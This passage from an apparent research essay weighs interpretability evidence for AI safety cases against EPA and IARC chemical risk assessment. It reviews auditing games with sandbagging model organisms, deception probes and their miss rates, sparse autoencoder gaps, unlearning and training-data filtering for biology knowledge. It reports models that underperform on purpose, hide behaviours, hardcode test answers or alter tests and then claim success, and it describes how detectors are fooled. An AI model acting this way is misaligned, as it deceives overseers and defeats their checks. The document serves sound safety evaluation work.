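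In another case, the autoencoder found the evidence but the agent failed to use it. The model habitually faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder displayed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the truth, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. A developer therefore needs to measure the miss rate of its whole procedure, including the person or model that interprets the readings, because the accuracy of the autoencoder or probe alone will overstate how well the procedure works.

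The agent's success also depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. A stronger agent would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think they could have got more out of their tools. But a developer that had validated its method only on the easiest group would greatly underestimate how much the method misses.

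### The sandbagging games

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested something closer to the developer's problem. Their red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were underperforming on purpose and on which tests. Two were doing so, one called Cedar on many tests and one called Oak only on a cybersecurity test. Each scored at least 10 points higher on some test when the red team supplied a hidden trigger, which showed that it had the ability.

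The other three models were harmless. In this game, unlike the one that Marks and colleagues ran, the red team could give harmless models odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language. The blue team had the weights, the test transcripts and a weaker model it knew was harmless. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and running probes. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations.

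#### Without further training

In the first phase, the blue team classified only one model correctly, Oak, which it flagged as a sandbagger. It was also more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was in fact sandbagging, but its wrong answers resembled those of a weaker model, so neither the transcripts nor the prompts revealed this. The team's stated confidence may be somewhat exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90 per cent confidence to get credit for catching a sandbagger.

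In one false alarm, the team was 95 per cent confident that a model called Yew was sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the reference model, which the team knew to be harmless, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it saw ordinary incompetence as suspicious. A developer that expects each new model to beat its predecessor could make the same mistake.

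The probes were more accurate than the team's own judgement. The team had trained them on statements that each model processed after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave high scores on Cedar across many tests, a more consistent pattern than on any other model. The team noticed this but did not trust the probes enough to act on it.

The team had some reason to doubt its probes. Double negatives and repeated answer options set them off on two models, one of them harmless, and the team had no clean way to correct for this. A third model looked suspicious only because the team had compared its scores with a small set of ordinary conversations. When the researchers used a larger and more varied set after the game, the effect disappeared. Even on Cedar, the probes tended to indicate more deception when the model played noughts and crosses well than when it played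 badly on purpose.

The probes failed on Oak, but the team caught the failure by telling each model to sandbag and checking whether the probe's score rose as performance fell. On Oak the score did not rise, so the team disregarded the probe there. An assessor could ask for the same check before accepting any flat reading. If a probe stays flat when the developer tells the model to misbehave, a flat reading provides no reassurance when the model appears to behave well. Passing the check is only a minimum, though, because a model may represent instructed sandbagging differently from sandbagging it learned in training.

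#### With further training

In the second phase the team trained models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much their scores on that test improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team became 96 per cent confident that Cedar was sandbagging. The team also dropped its accusation against one harmless model but wrongly cleared Oak. Two of its five final classifications were correct.

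The method was better than this score suggests. The team had run out of time to train Oak on the cybersecurity test. When they later trained it on that test, its score rose by about 35 points. Training on other tests had not helped, because Oak underperformed so selectively.

But training also raised some harmless models' scores. One gained 10 points on a test of difficult science questions, and the reference model, which was known to be harmless, gained 10 points on a reasoning test. An improvement shows that the model could do better, but not that it had been holding back.

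That distinction matters to anyone trying to catch a dishonest model, but less to a developer worried only that a score understates the model's ability. That developer can train the model on the test and use the higher score, as Taylor and colleagues recommend in the short term. A probe may therefore be unnecessary for addressing the presumption that scores understate ability, which is the one it seemed best suited to address.

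Training also has limits. It requires correct demonstrations, which exist for multiple-choice virology but perhaps not for planning months of laboratory work. A model might also perform well whenever it recognises that it is in training and keep underperforming elsewhere. Internal evidence could be most valuable on open-ended tasks, where demonstrations are scarce, but the games only included tasks with clear right answers.

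After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak. They found active features related to errors, hedging and refusal, which might have aroused suspicion. But in the unmodified model, the most active feature during tests concerned refusing unethical requests, so a blue team could have accused that model too. The researchers disagreed about whether autoencoders would have helped, and they warned that a method's success after the answers are known is weak evidence that it would have worked during the game.

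The blue team did better in an earlier trial game with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. The two games covered only ten models and one blue team, which Taylor and colleagues say is too few to estimate a miss rate.

Newer blind tests extend the design to other kinds of sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors examined the record of a single research project without knowing whether the researcher had sabotaged it.

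### How a deception probe's miss rate changed

The blue team's probes followed a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). The paper reports that a linear probe trained on pairs of prompts, one encouraging honesty and the other deception, caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this result at AISI only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the published method and its code. The method averages the scores of the tokens in each response and sets the cut-off at the average that 1 per cent of harmless responses exceed. The code instead set the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the harmless responses. When Cooney and colleagues set the cut-off as the method described, the probe caught 73.2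 per cent of deceptive responses in a role-playing test. Its miss rate rose from 4 to about 27 per cent, although neither the model nor the probe's direction had changed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the choice of cut-off was unstable.

A developer that relies on such a figure should therefore fix the cut-off before the blind test and have someone else rerun the calculation. But even a correct figure applies only to the kind of deception tested. Here the models were mostly following prompts that encouraged them to deceive, whereas developers worry about models that learn to deceive during training.

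#### From instructed lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues compared the two directly. They instructed 31 models to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly, then built 13 model organisms with hidden behaviours. One assumed that every user was a woman and tailored its answers accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

They tried three detectors that rely on activations or on the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. The first was the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second was a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards each answer. The researchers measured

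balanced accuracy = (share of lies caught + share of honest answers passed) / 2,

on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The median results were as follows.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers had set every cut-off to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. If the first probe still had that false alarm rate on the trained models, a score of 0.52 would mean it caught only 5 per cent of the lies, since (0.05 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.52.

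Given a random lie and a random honest answer, the probe still scored the lie higher about 75 per cent of the time, but the old cut-off no longer separated the two groups. To find a better cut-off, a developer would need known lies of the new kind, which it doesn't have when it examines a model that may or may not be lying.

A fourth detector, an AI model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates the detector's ability, because the researchers deliberately built model organisms whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

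To find out why the probes failed, the researchers took an original model, without the organism's training, and instructed it to behave like the organism that hides its knowledge of the user's gender. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still did no better than guessing, so it apparently could not recognise this kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version but did worse on the trained one, which suggests that training made the lie harder to detect. The researchers had fitted a new probe to each model organism, so this result suggests that refitting a probe to the final version of a model, though sensible, may not restore the probe's accuracy.

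### Knowing which answers are lies

The virus team can prove that its model organisms have the dangerous knowledge by getting them to answer the questions. The red team in the sandbagging game could prove hidden ability with a trigger. Deception is harder to prove, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples they need to evaluate such detectors. The most serious risk comes from strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to bring about some outcome, which they compare to a poker player's bluff. Much of what researchers study may be closer to an opossum playing dead. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply react to the name,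 without trying to make Alice believe anything.

If reflexive and deliberate deception work differently inside the model, testing a probe on one may reveal nothing about how well it detects the other. A probe that detects reflexive deception might miss deliberate deception, so good results on the first would be falsely reassuring. Poor results would not prove the probe useless either, since it might still detect deliberate deception.

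Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one test scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to answer the president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, lied to the president but also described the agent's posture and racing pulse, so it may have been writing a story about a liar rather than trying to deceive anyone. In other cases, a prompt seems to change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this identity so firmly that they thought it was better described as mistaken than as lying.

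These doubts affect the main benchmarks. Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on both instructed and trained lies, and Cooney and colleagues report that the established detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings. One part of the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, including virology. If a model answers correctly when the question is phrased innocently, but wrongly when the user claims the answer will help build a weapon, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie.

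Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of this test on Gemma 3 27B, another Google model. It often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so it is doubtful that it was trying to deceive the user. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusals to check the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on this part of the benchmark. The checking model disagreed with 34 per cent of the labels on supposed lies and 13 per cent of those on honest answers. Roughly a third of the questions in the underlying set may have wrong or ambiguous answer keys. If a third of the supposed lies were really honest answers, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss a third of them. The researchers are unsure how much the errors affected published results.

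#### Tests made only of detectable lies

Researchers can improve the labels by using cases where the model writes that it intends to deceive. This works reasonably well for current models, but it leaves out deception that a model doesn't put into words. A probe validated this way may have learned to recognise only written plans, which a person could have found by reading.

Cooney and colleagues identify a deeper circularity. To show that a model organism is lying, its builders must show what it really believes, and any method that does this is a lie detector of a kind. The test set therefore contains only lies that somebody could detect in some setting. The measured miss rate is likely to understate how often the method misses lies that nobody can detect, which are the ones that would worry a developer most.

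Seven families of existing model organisms also showed little evidence of the hidden beliefs their builders intended. One organism trained to believe that the user was a woman treated the user as a man 23 per cent of the time on new tasks. Taylor and colleagues had similar doubts about their own sandbagging models, which may have learned to underperform by reflex, without understanding that they were doing so.

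Some presumptions are therefore easier to test than others. Developers can build a reliable test set for the presumption that a model has dangerous knowledge, because a model organism can demonstrate that knowledge. They can do nearly as well for hidden ability, but they currently have no comparable way to check the labels for hidden aims. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors may still help as one auditing tool among many, but they consider current detectors far from able to support a claim such as a 95 per cent probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Rebutting the presumption of a hidden aim would require something close to that claim.

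### The counterpart of human relevance

A method that detects problems reliably in model organisms may still fail on the developer's own model, so a cautious assessor should assume that its record does not carry over until the developer provides evidence that it does. EPA faces a similar question when a chemical causes tumours in animals. It assumes that the result is relevant to humans until evidence rules this out, because the tumours are a sign of danger, whereas a detector's good record is a reason for reassurance.

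A planted property may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that develops gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. Taylor and colleagues add that a single demonstration may undo planted sandbagging more easily than sandbagging that serves a model's own goals.

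Underperformance that a red team trains into a model may also be harder to find than underperformance a model develops on its own. The red team taught Cedar and Oak directly when to underperform, so they never had to reason about it. A model that worked out for itself that it should hide an ability might do that reasoning in writing, where a person could read it, or in activations that a probe would recognise more easily.

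EPA's tenfold allowance for differences between species assumes that people are more sensitive than test animals. An assessor of AI models cannot adjust a miss rate in the same way without knowing whether natural properties are harder or easier to detect than planted ones.

#### Evidence that probes can transfer

Some results are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on Qwen models that also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two models from other developers. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so the researchers described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. The probe also worked across languages and across different ways of getting a model to lie. Cooney and colleagues found that all four of their detectors tended to be better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models.

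Probes can fail when the style of the text changes, but training them on several styles may solve much of that problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that standard probes on Google's Gemma 3 models separated honest from deceptive text almost perfectly on clean benchmarks but became unreliable when the style changed. Probes trained on several styles scored about 0.98 on styles they had not seen, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The virus team could likewise train its probe on laboratory notes, forum posts and casual questions as well as textbook passages.

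These findings make it less likely that probes are fitted to only one model or one kind of prompt. But they don't address the gap that Cooney and colleagues found between lies a model is instructed to tell and lies it learns to tell in training. A probe could transfer perfectly from one instructed model to another and still miss a model that had learned to lie in training.

#### Long sessions, changed weights and missing patterns

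Activation probes also perform poorly on long texts and many-turn conversations, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). If the virus team validates its probe only on single questions, its evidence does not cover a model that works unattended for hours on a research project, where a user could spread a dangerous request over many steps.

Further training changes a model's weights, and therefore the activations that a probe reads. A direction that tracked virology before the training may track something slightly different afterward, so a developer's tests of its method on an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

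A capable model might also recognise that researchers are testing a lie detector and make its lies easier to catch during the test than in real use. Cooney and colleagues knew of no study that had examined this directly. Red teams usually have far less computing power than the developers of the largest models, so their model organisms may be easier to catch than anything full-scale training produces.

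All of these problems raise the question of whether the cases a detector is meant to catch have something in common inside the model. The detector can carry over to new cases only if they do. Smith and colleagues use a chess program to show why they might not. The program may often win by moving one piece to uncover an attack from another, and its opponents may learn to expect this tactic. But the program may contain nothing that represents the tactic, because each move comes from a separate search through possible positions. If deception is like this, a model could regularly deceive people without an internal signal common to every case.

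### What evidence would support transfer

The most direct evidence would come from testing the method on properties that nobody planted. This is feasible for dangerous knowledge, because large models learn specialised subjects from ordinary training text and a developer can establish what they know by asking them. The virus team could choose a harmless but equally technical field, find models that learned it to different degrees, and have investigators who haven't been told the answers use the team's method to identify which models know it. If they succeeded, this would show that the method can detect knowledge acquired in the usual way, though it would not prove that the method works on virology.

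Deception that arises naturally is harder to use. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act in the world, because a model's actions can contradict its statements. A coding model that alters a test to make its program pass, and then reports that the program works, provides better evidence of deception than a character in a story. The model may still be following a habit learned from being rewarded for passing tests, and labeling each case would take careful investigation. But a detector that caught such cases in a blind test would at least have worked on behavior its builders did not create.

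The developer should also test several model families and several ways of planting the property, and report the worst result along with the average. In *AuditBench*, an average over all 56 models would hide the difference between the easiest and hardest groups. The main *AuditBench* results and both sandbaggers in the final game come from Llama 3.3 70B, which may be unusual. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of this model about four of the *AuditBench* behaviours, none of which it had learned. It falsely confessed in 17.5 to 20 per cent of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. A method that relies on a model's confessions could therefore perform very differently on another family.

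Finally, the developer has to repeat the validation on the version it will release. It should refit the probe, fix the cut-off, check that the probe responds when the model follows an instruction to misbehave, and build new model organisms from the final weights for a blind team to investigate. The test conversations should be as long as those in the intended use. If the developer trains the model further, it should treat the old miss rate as out of date until it has rerun the tests.

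This takes time that a release schedule may not allow. The blue team in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours for five models, not counting preparation, and still did not try its best method on the one test that would have exposed Oak.

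## Excluding other routes to the same harm

A detector can catch every hidden property that researchers plant and still miss an unforeseen route to the same harm. The same problem arose with DEHP, a chemical added to PVC to make it flexible. IARC accepted an explanation of how DEHP causes tumours in rodents and relaxed the chemical's cancer classification. It reversed that decision 11 years later, after mice without the receptor on which the explanation depended had also developed tumours.

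### How DEHP's classification changed

DEHP gives rats and mice liver tumours. Their bodies break it down into a substance that activates PPARα, a receptor that controls genes for processing fats. The proposed explanation is that this makes liver cells divide more and die less often, and abnormal cells then multiply into tumours. Ito and Nakajima (2008), in *PPARα- and DEHP-Induced Cancers*, report that people also have the receptor, but only about a tenth as much of it as rodents.

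In February 2000 an IARC panel concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to people. IARC moved DEHP from Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", to Group 3, "not classifiable".

The best experiment behind the explanation used mice bred without the receptor PPARα, but it tested Wy-14,643, a compound that toxicologists often use to study the receptor, instead of DEHP. After 11 months, all six ordinary mice had several liver tumours each, while the nine mice without the receptor had none. For DEHP there was only a 24-week study, in which mice without the receptor showed none of the usual early changes in the liver. DEHP takes longer than Wy-14,643 to cause tumours, so 24 weeks may have been too short for any to appear. *A Reexamination of the PPAR-α Activation Mode of Action*, by Guyton, Chiu and colleagues at EPA (2009), points out that supporters of the explanation assumed that a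 long study of DEHP "would provide the same results".

Yuki Ito and colleagues published that long study in 2007. They fed DEHP to both kinds of mice for 22 months and counted how many developed liver tumours:

| Diet | Ordinary mice | Mice without PPARα |
|---|---|---|
| No DEHP | 0% | 4% |
| 0.05% DEHP | 10% | 25.8% |

The tumours also formed in mice without the receptor. They appeared more common in those mice, but that difference may be due to chance. Guyton and colleagues compared these results with an earlier study of another mouse strain and found no statistically significant difference between the groups at any dose. Among mice without the receptor, however, they found that benign tumours were significantly more common in exposed mice than in unexposed ones.

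#### Doubts about the new result

Mice without PPARα also develop liver tumours spontaneously in old age. In another laboratory, 6 of 12 such mice had benign liver tumours at about two years old, compared with 5 of 22 ordinary mice. Ito and Nakajima therefore could not tell whether DEHP had caused new tumours or promoted ones that would have appeared anyway. They also found that different genes were active in the tumours of the two kinds of mice. PPARα normally restrains inflammation, so removing it may have opened a route to cancer that matters little in an ordinary mouse.

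This doubt does not restore the argument for human safety, which relied partly on people having less PPARα than mice. A mouse with none is the extreme case of that difference. If a shortage of PPARα makes another route more important, people might be more vulnerable to harm by that route than ordinary mice are.

Researchers have proposed candidates for the other route. *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis* points to growth factors that immune cells in the liver release without PPARα. *Plasticizers May Activate Human Hepatic Peroxisome Proliferator-Activated Receptor α Less Than That* suggests a second receptor, CAR. DEHP activates CAR but Wy-14,643 does not, so an experiment with Wy-14,643 could not have revealed a route through CAR.

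Another experiment tested whether activating PPARα is enough to cause cancer. Researchers bred mice in which the receptor was permanently active in liver cells. The cells divided more, as the explanation predicted, but none of the more than 20 mice had tumours before a year of age. Ordinary mice given Wy-14,643 had visible growths after 11 months. Tumours might have appeared later in the altered mice, but extra cell division was evidently not the whole cause. Guyton and colleagues concluded that the evidence casts doubt on whether the mechanism is necessary or sufficient for the tumours.

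#### The reversal and the continuing defence

An IARC working group returned DEHP to Group 2B in February 2011. By then, according to *Research Recommendations for Selected IARC-Classified Agents*, several lines of evidence suggested that DEHP causes cancer in more than one way, and some of those ways might be relevant to people.

Many toxicologists still defend the original reasoning for related chemicals. *Assessment of the Mode of Action Underlying the Effects of GenX* cites a review that found an "overwhelming body of evidence" against human relevance. *Mode‐of‐Action and Human Relevance Assessment for Diisononyl Phthalate‐Induced Liver Tumors in Rodents* defends it for DINP, a common replacement for older plasticisers. It accepts that DINP activates the receptor in people but finds no sign in human cells of the later steps that lead to tumours.

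In June 2026 another working group nevertheless put DINP in Group 2B. IARC (2026) cites liver tumours in mice and rats, as well as kidney tumours and leukaemia in rats, which an explanation of liver tumours does not address. The classification concerns whether DINP can cause cancer, not how large the risk is. Even if the receptor explanation accounts for most of the liver tumours, it does not show that DINP is harmless.

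### Testing whether the account is complete

In its framework, EPA asks assessors to consider other modes of action. The equivalent question for an AI model is whether the developer's account of the model's internals covers every way it could produce the harm.

The virus team could run an experiment on its model like the one on mice without the receptor. If it believes it has found all the components the model uses to answer dangerous virology questions, it would ablate them all together, then try as hard as it could to get the answers back with varied prompts, longer sessions and further training. The account is incomplete if the answers return, and stronger if they don't, provided the team tried hard enough.

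The DEHP case shows two ways a team might fail to rule out other routes. The team could run the test on a convenient substitute, as toxicologists did with Wy-14,643 and as Anthropic's imagined developer does with three model organisms. It could also stop testing too early, since an ablated model that fails at single questions might still work out the answer over several hours with a search tool.

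Finding that a model still produces the harm after components are removed can also mislead, because the removal may have pushed the model onto a route it would not normally take, much as removing PPARα may have changed how the mice got cancer. Such a backup route would refute the claim that the model cannot produce the harm without those components, but not the claim that it normally relies on them.

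In Anthropic's sketch, the imagined developer claims that its methods will detect "with high probability" any concerning reasoning that occurs consistently enough to cause a bad outcome. This careful wording allows for a rare lapse, but not for a whole type of reasoning that the methods cannot detect. Sparse autoencoders could miss such a type in several ways.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

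An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation vector perfectly. If *h* is the original vector and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, then

*h* = *ĥ* + *e*,

where *e* is the error. The model computes with all of *h*, but a monitor that reads only the autoencoder's entries has no access to *e*.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be large. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, the autoencoders accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving 29 per cent. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical error was about √0.29, or 0.54, times the typical activation's distance from the average activation. Some of that error may have been noise, but what an autoencoder fails to reconstruct could still be important.

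The virus team can check whether the error matters by running the model on *ĥ* instead of *h*. If the model answers the virology questions as well as before, it did not need *e*. If its virology score falls much further than its scores in other subjects, *e* probably contains relevant information. If all the scores fall by similar amounts, the substitution may have damaged the model in general. A probe does not leave out *e*, because it reads *h* directly, but it detects only the property that the team trained it to find.

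#### Features that nobody found

Autoencoders mostly find common features, so they may miss the ones for dangerous virology, which is rare in ordinary text. Finding the same features with a second autoencoder would offer little reassurance, since both are likely to miss rare ones.

The developer can also overlook a feature that the autoencoder did find. In the sketch, the developer lists "human concepts relevant to sabotage", such as deception and secret agendas, and a weaker model helps match features to the list. But a capable model may organise a task around a distinction that people have no word for. The weaker model might then give the feature an unremarkable label, or one that describes only its most common use.

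Anthropic partly allows for this by also looking for features that become active when researchers instruct or steer the model to misbehave, which does not require anyone to name the concept in advance. However, the experiments with lie detectors suggest that a model following an instruction to misbehave may use different features from one that learned to misbehave in training.

#### Harm from harmless parts

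Sometimes no single feature is worrying. A model might have one feature for respiratory viruses, another for laboratory protocols and a third for step-by-step instructions. Each would be active in ordinary teaching, and two together may be common in a university course. Only a particular combination of all three, in a particular context, would indicate a dangerous answer.

An autoencoder of the size that Korznikov and colleagues used has 73,728 entries, which form about 2.7 billion pairs and 67 trillion sets of three, too many for anyone to label or ablate them all. The team could train a classifier on many entries at once, but would need examples of the dangerous combinations to do so, and would again be searching for something it already knew about.

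These gaps matter more for a claim that a harm is impossible than for a monitor, whose miss rate a developer can measure. Finding a circuit that looks complete does not close the gaps, because other circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well. A developer who claims that a harm is impossible needs some evidence that does not depend on having found every part.

### Removing knowledge after training

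The virus team's most useful finding would be that its model never learned the dangerous material. This is also among the hardest claims to test by examining the model's internals, because the team has to distinguish knowledge the model lacks from knowledge it has but is not using.

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, trains small additions to the model that are meant to keep its activations the same on harmless text and change them on text about a dangerous subject. The changed activations should point in directions unrelated to the original ones, so that the model can no longer process the subject normally.

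A model may do badly on a test after unlearning even though its weights still contain the knowledge. In 2024 Deeb and Roger asked whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites their work among many studies in which further training undid such safeguards, often within a few hundred steps. This may be because later training, as Jain and colleagues found in 2023, rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which more training can remove.

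This is a serious problem for interpretability evidence in particular, because circuit breaking aims to erase whatever a linear method could read from the activations. The virus team's linear probe might therefore show no signal on a treated model, and the model might also fail the virology test. Both results would suggest that the model lacks virology knowledge, even though it might still have it.

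Further training can reveal that a model still has knowledge it seemed to have lost. O'Brien and colleagues took models that had undergone circuit breaking and trained them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to biology. The circuit breaking quickly stopped working. General articles could hardly have taught the models the specialist facts needed for the test, so most of that knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

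### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tests the alternative of keeping the knowledge out from the start. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text, and for the others they first removed documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons.

The researchers built the filter from a list of technical terms. In its strictest form, it discarded every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

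#### Measuring what the models knew

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The unfiltered model scored about 50 per cent, which by itself would be weak evidence that it knew much biology.

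O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the test. In one, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the other, they kept 1,076 questions and had the model rate each answer separately, so that it could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had undergone circuit breaking.

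Circuit breaking would therefore look like the better way to remove knowledge if the multiple-choice test were the only measure. The ranking changed when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge.

#### Trying to restore the knowledge

The researchers trained each model further on scientific text related to the dangerous subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Training the filtered models on WikiText instead did not change their scores.

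A more successful attack altered the filtered models' activations directly. This raised their scores on the multiple-choice version, but not on the version where they rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the attack helped the models guess well without giving them any knowledge.

In another experiment, the researchers added false information about dangerous biology to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to retrain. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead, although false text should not teach correct facts. The researchers think text that sounded like biology may have helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score after further training therefore does not prove that a model had hidden knowledge, and an assessor should check what the extra training taught.

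These results are the best evidence here that a developer can keep knowledge of a subject out of a model, but the models were small and not meant to match the strongest ones. In addition, WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, whereas planning an attack would require other skills. A much larger model might infer some missing facts from the ordinary biology that a filter leaves in. The experiments do not show how quickly that risk grows with model size.

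### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

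Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using dangerous information even when that information was supplied to them. Models with both safeguards therefore resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one alone. But none of the models withstood attacks that combined further training with supplied documents.

The open-book test is a weak measure of how much help a real user would get. If a non-expert can answer the question by reading the abstract, a model that can do the same gives them almost no extra help. The researchers similarly argue that a person who can give a model access to a search engine can usually search without the model. A model that combines many papers, identifies where they conflict and fills in the steps they omit would give real help. This case is harder to address because the model would be relying on general scientific skill, which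 a developer does not want to remove.

For the virus team, then, even perfect evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge would address only part of the presumption. It might show that the model cannot supply the facts from memory, but not that it cannot help someone who already has the documents. If the developer keeps the weights secure, it can control which documents and tools the model receives, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving sensitive databases only to trusted users. Once someone else has a copy of the weights, the developer cannot control what that copy receives.

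### Which claims of absence need other evidence

Internal evidence is strongest for claims with clear limits, such as what a model did on a fixed set of questions, and weaker for claims about what the model could do.

| Claim | Is internal evidence enough? | What else an assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not rely on a certain component to answer these questions | Yes, if the team also ablated likely backups | Nothing more, for these questions |
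| These sessions involved no dangerous reasoning | Only with a measured miss rate | Blind tests on similar sessions |
| The model lacks a body of knowledge | No | Training-data records and further-training tests |
| The model cannot help a user who supplies documents | No | Tests with documents and tools |
| The model has no way to commit sabotage | No | Safeguards that work even if the claim is false |

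Training-data records are useful for claims about what a model knows, because it has to learn specialist facts from some source. They are probably less useful for claims about sabotage. Without ever reading about sabotage, a model could sabotage a company's software with ordinary programming skill, and it could learn a harmful habit from its training rewards.

#### Checking the training data

A record of what a developer filtered out does not prove that the filter caught everything. Suppose experts read 3,000 documents chosen at random from the text that remained and find nothing dangerous. They can be about 95 per cent confident that the share of dangerous documents is below 0.1 per cent. A collection of 200 million documents could still contain up to 200,000 dangerous ones. The experts would do better to search for the documents most likely to have slipped through, such as those in other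 languages or those that describe a method without its usual terms.

The record also has to cover every stage of training. A developer might filter the main dataset carefully, then add scientific papers in a later stage or let the model use a search tool during training. O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they did it or how they checked the result. Such descriptions are too vague for an outside assessor to make much use of.

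#### Training the model further

The developer can also check without relying on the records, by training a copy of the model on the missing subject and measuring how fast it learns. A model that has the knowledge but fails to use it should improve much faster than one that has to learn the subject from the new text.

How fast the copy learns means little without a comparison. If the copy takes 300 steps to reach 60 per cent on virology questions and a similar model that never saw the material takes 9,000, the copy almost certainly had a head start. If both take about 9,000 steps, the claim that the knowledge is absent becomes much more credible. Few developers could afford to train a second large model for comparison. They could use a smaller one, but larger models often learn faster from the same text, so the developer would have to separate greater learning ability from hidden knowledge,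 for example by measuring how fast both models learn another technical subject that neither has seen.

Interpretability teams could also use the filtered and unfiltered models released with *Deep Ignorance* to help validate their methods, since the models share an architecture and differ mainly in what they had the chance to learn. A good probe for dangerous biology should respond in the unfiltered model but not in the filtered one. A model that has undergone circuit breaking is a harder test. If the probe doesn't respond there either, it cannot distinguish a model that never learned the subject from one that could recover it after a little ordinary training.

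## Deciding how much caution to relax, and for how long

Suppose the virus team has done most of what an assessor could ask for. Its probe outperforms the random controls, and a blind team used it to identify all 56 model organisms that had the dangerous knowledge. A copy of the new model learned virology as slowly as a similar model that had never seen the subject, and the probe shows no signal on the new model. Most of the specialists the developer consults believe the model lacks the knowledge. About a third think the model might still have it, because knowledge that researchers plant may be easier to detect than knowledge a model picks up on its own. The developer must decide whether this evidence is enough to lift the filters on biology.

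### Competing standards of proof

The 1994 National Academies committee agreed that EPA needed principles for departing from default assumptions as well as for choosing them, but its members disagreed about what those principles should be.

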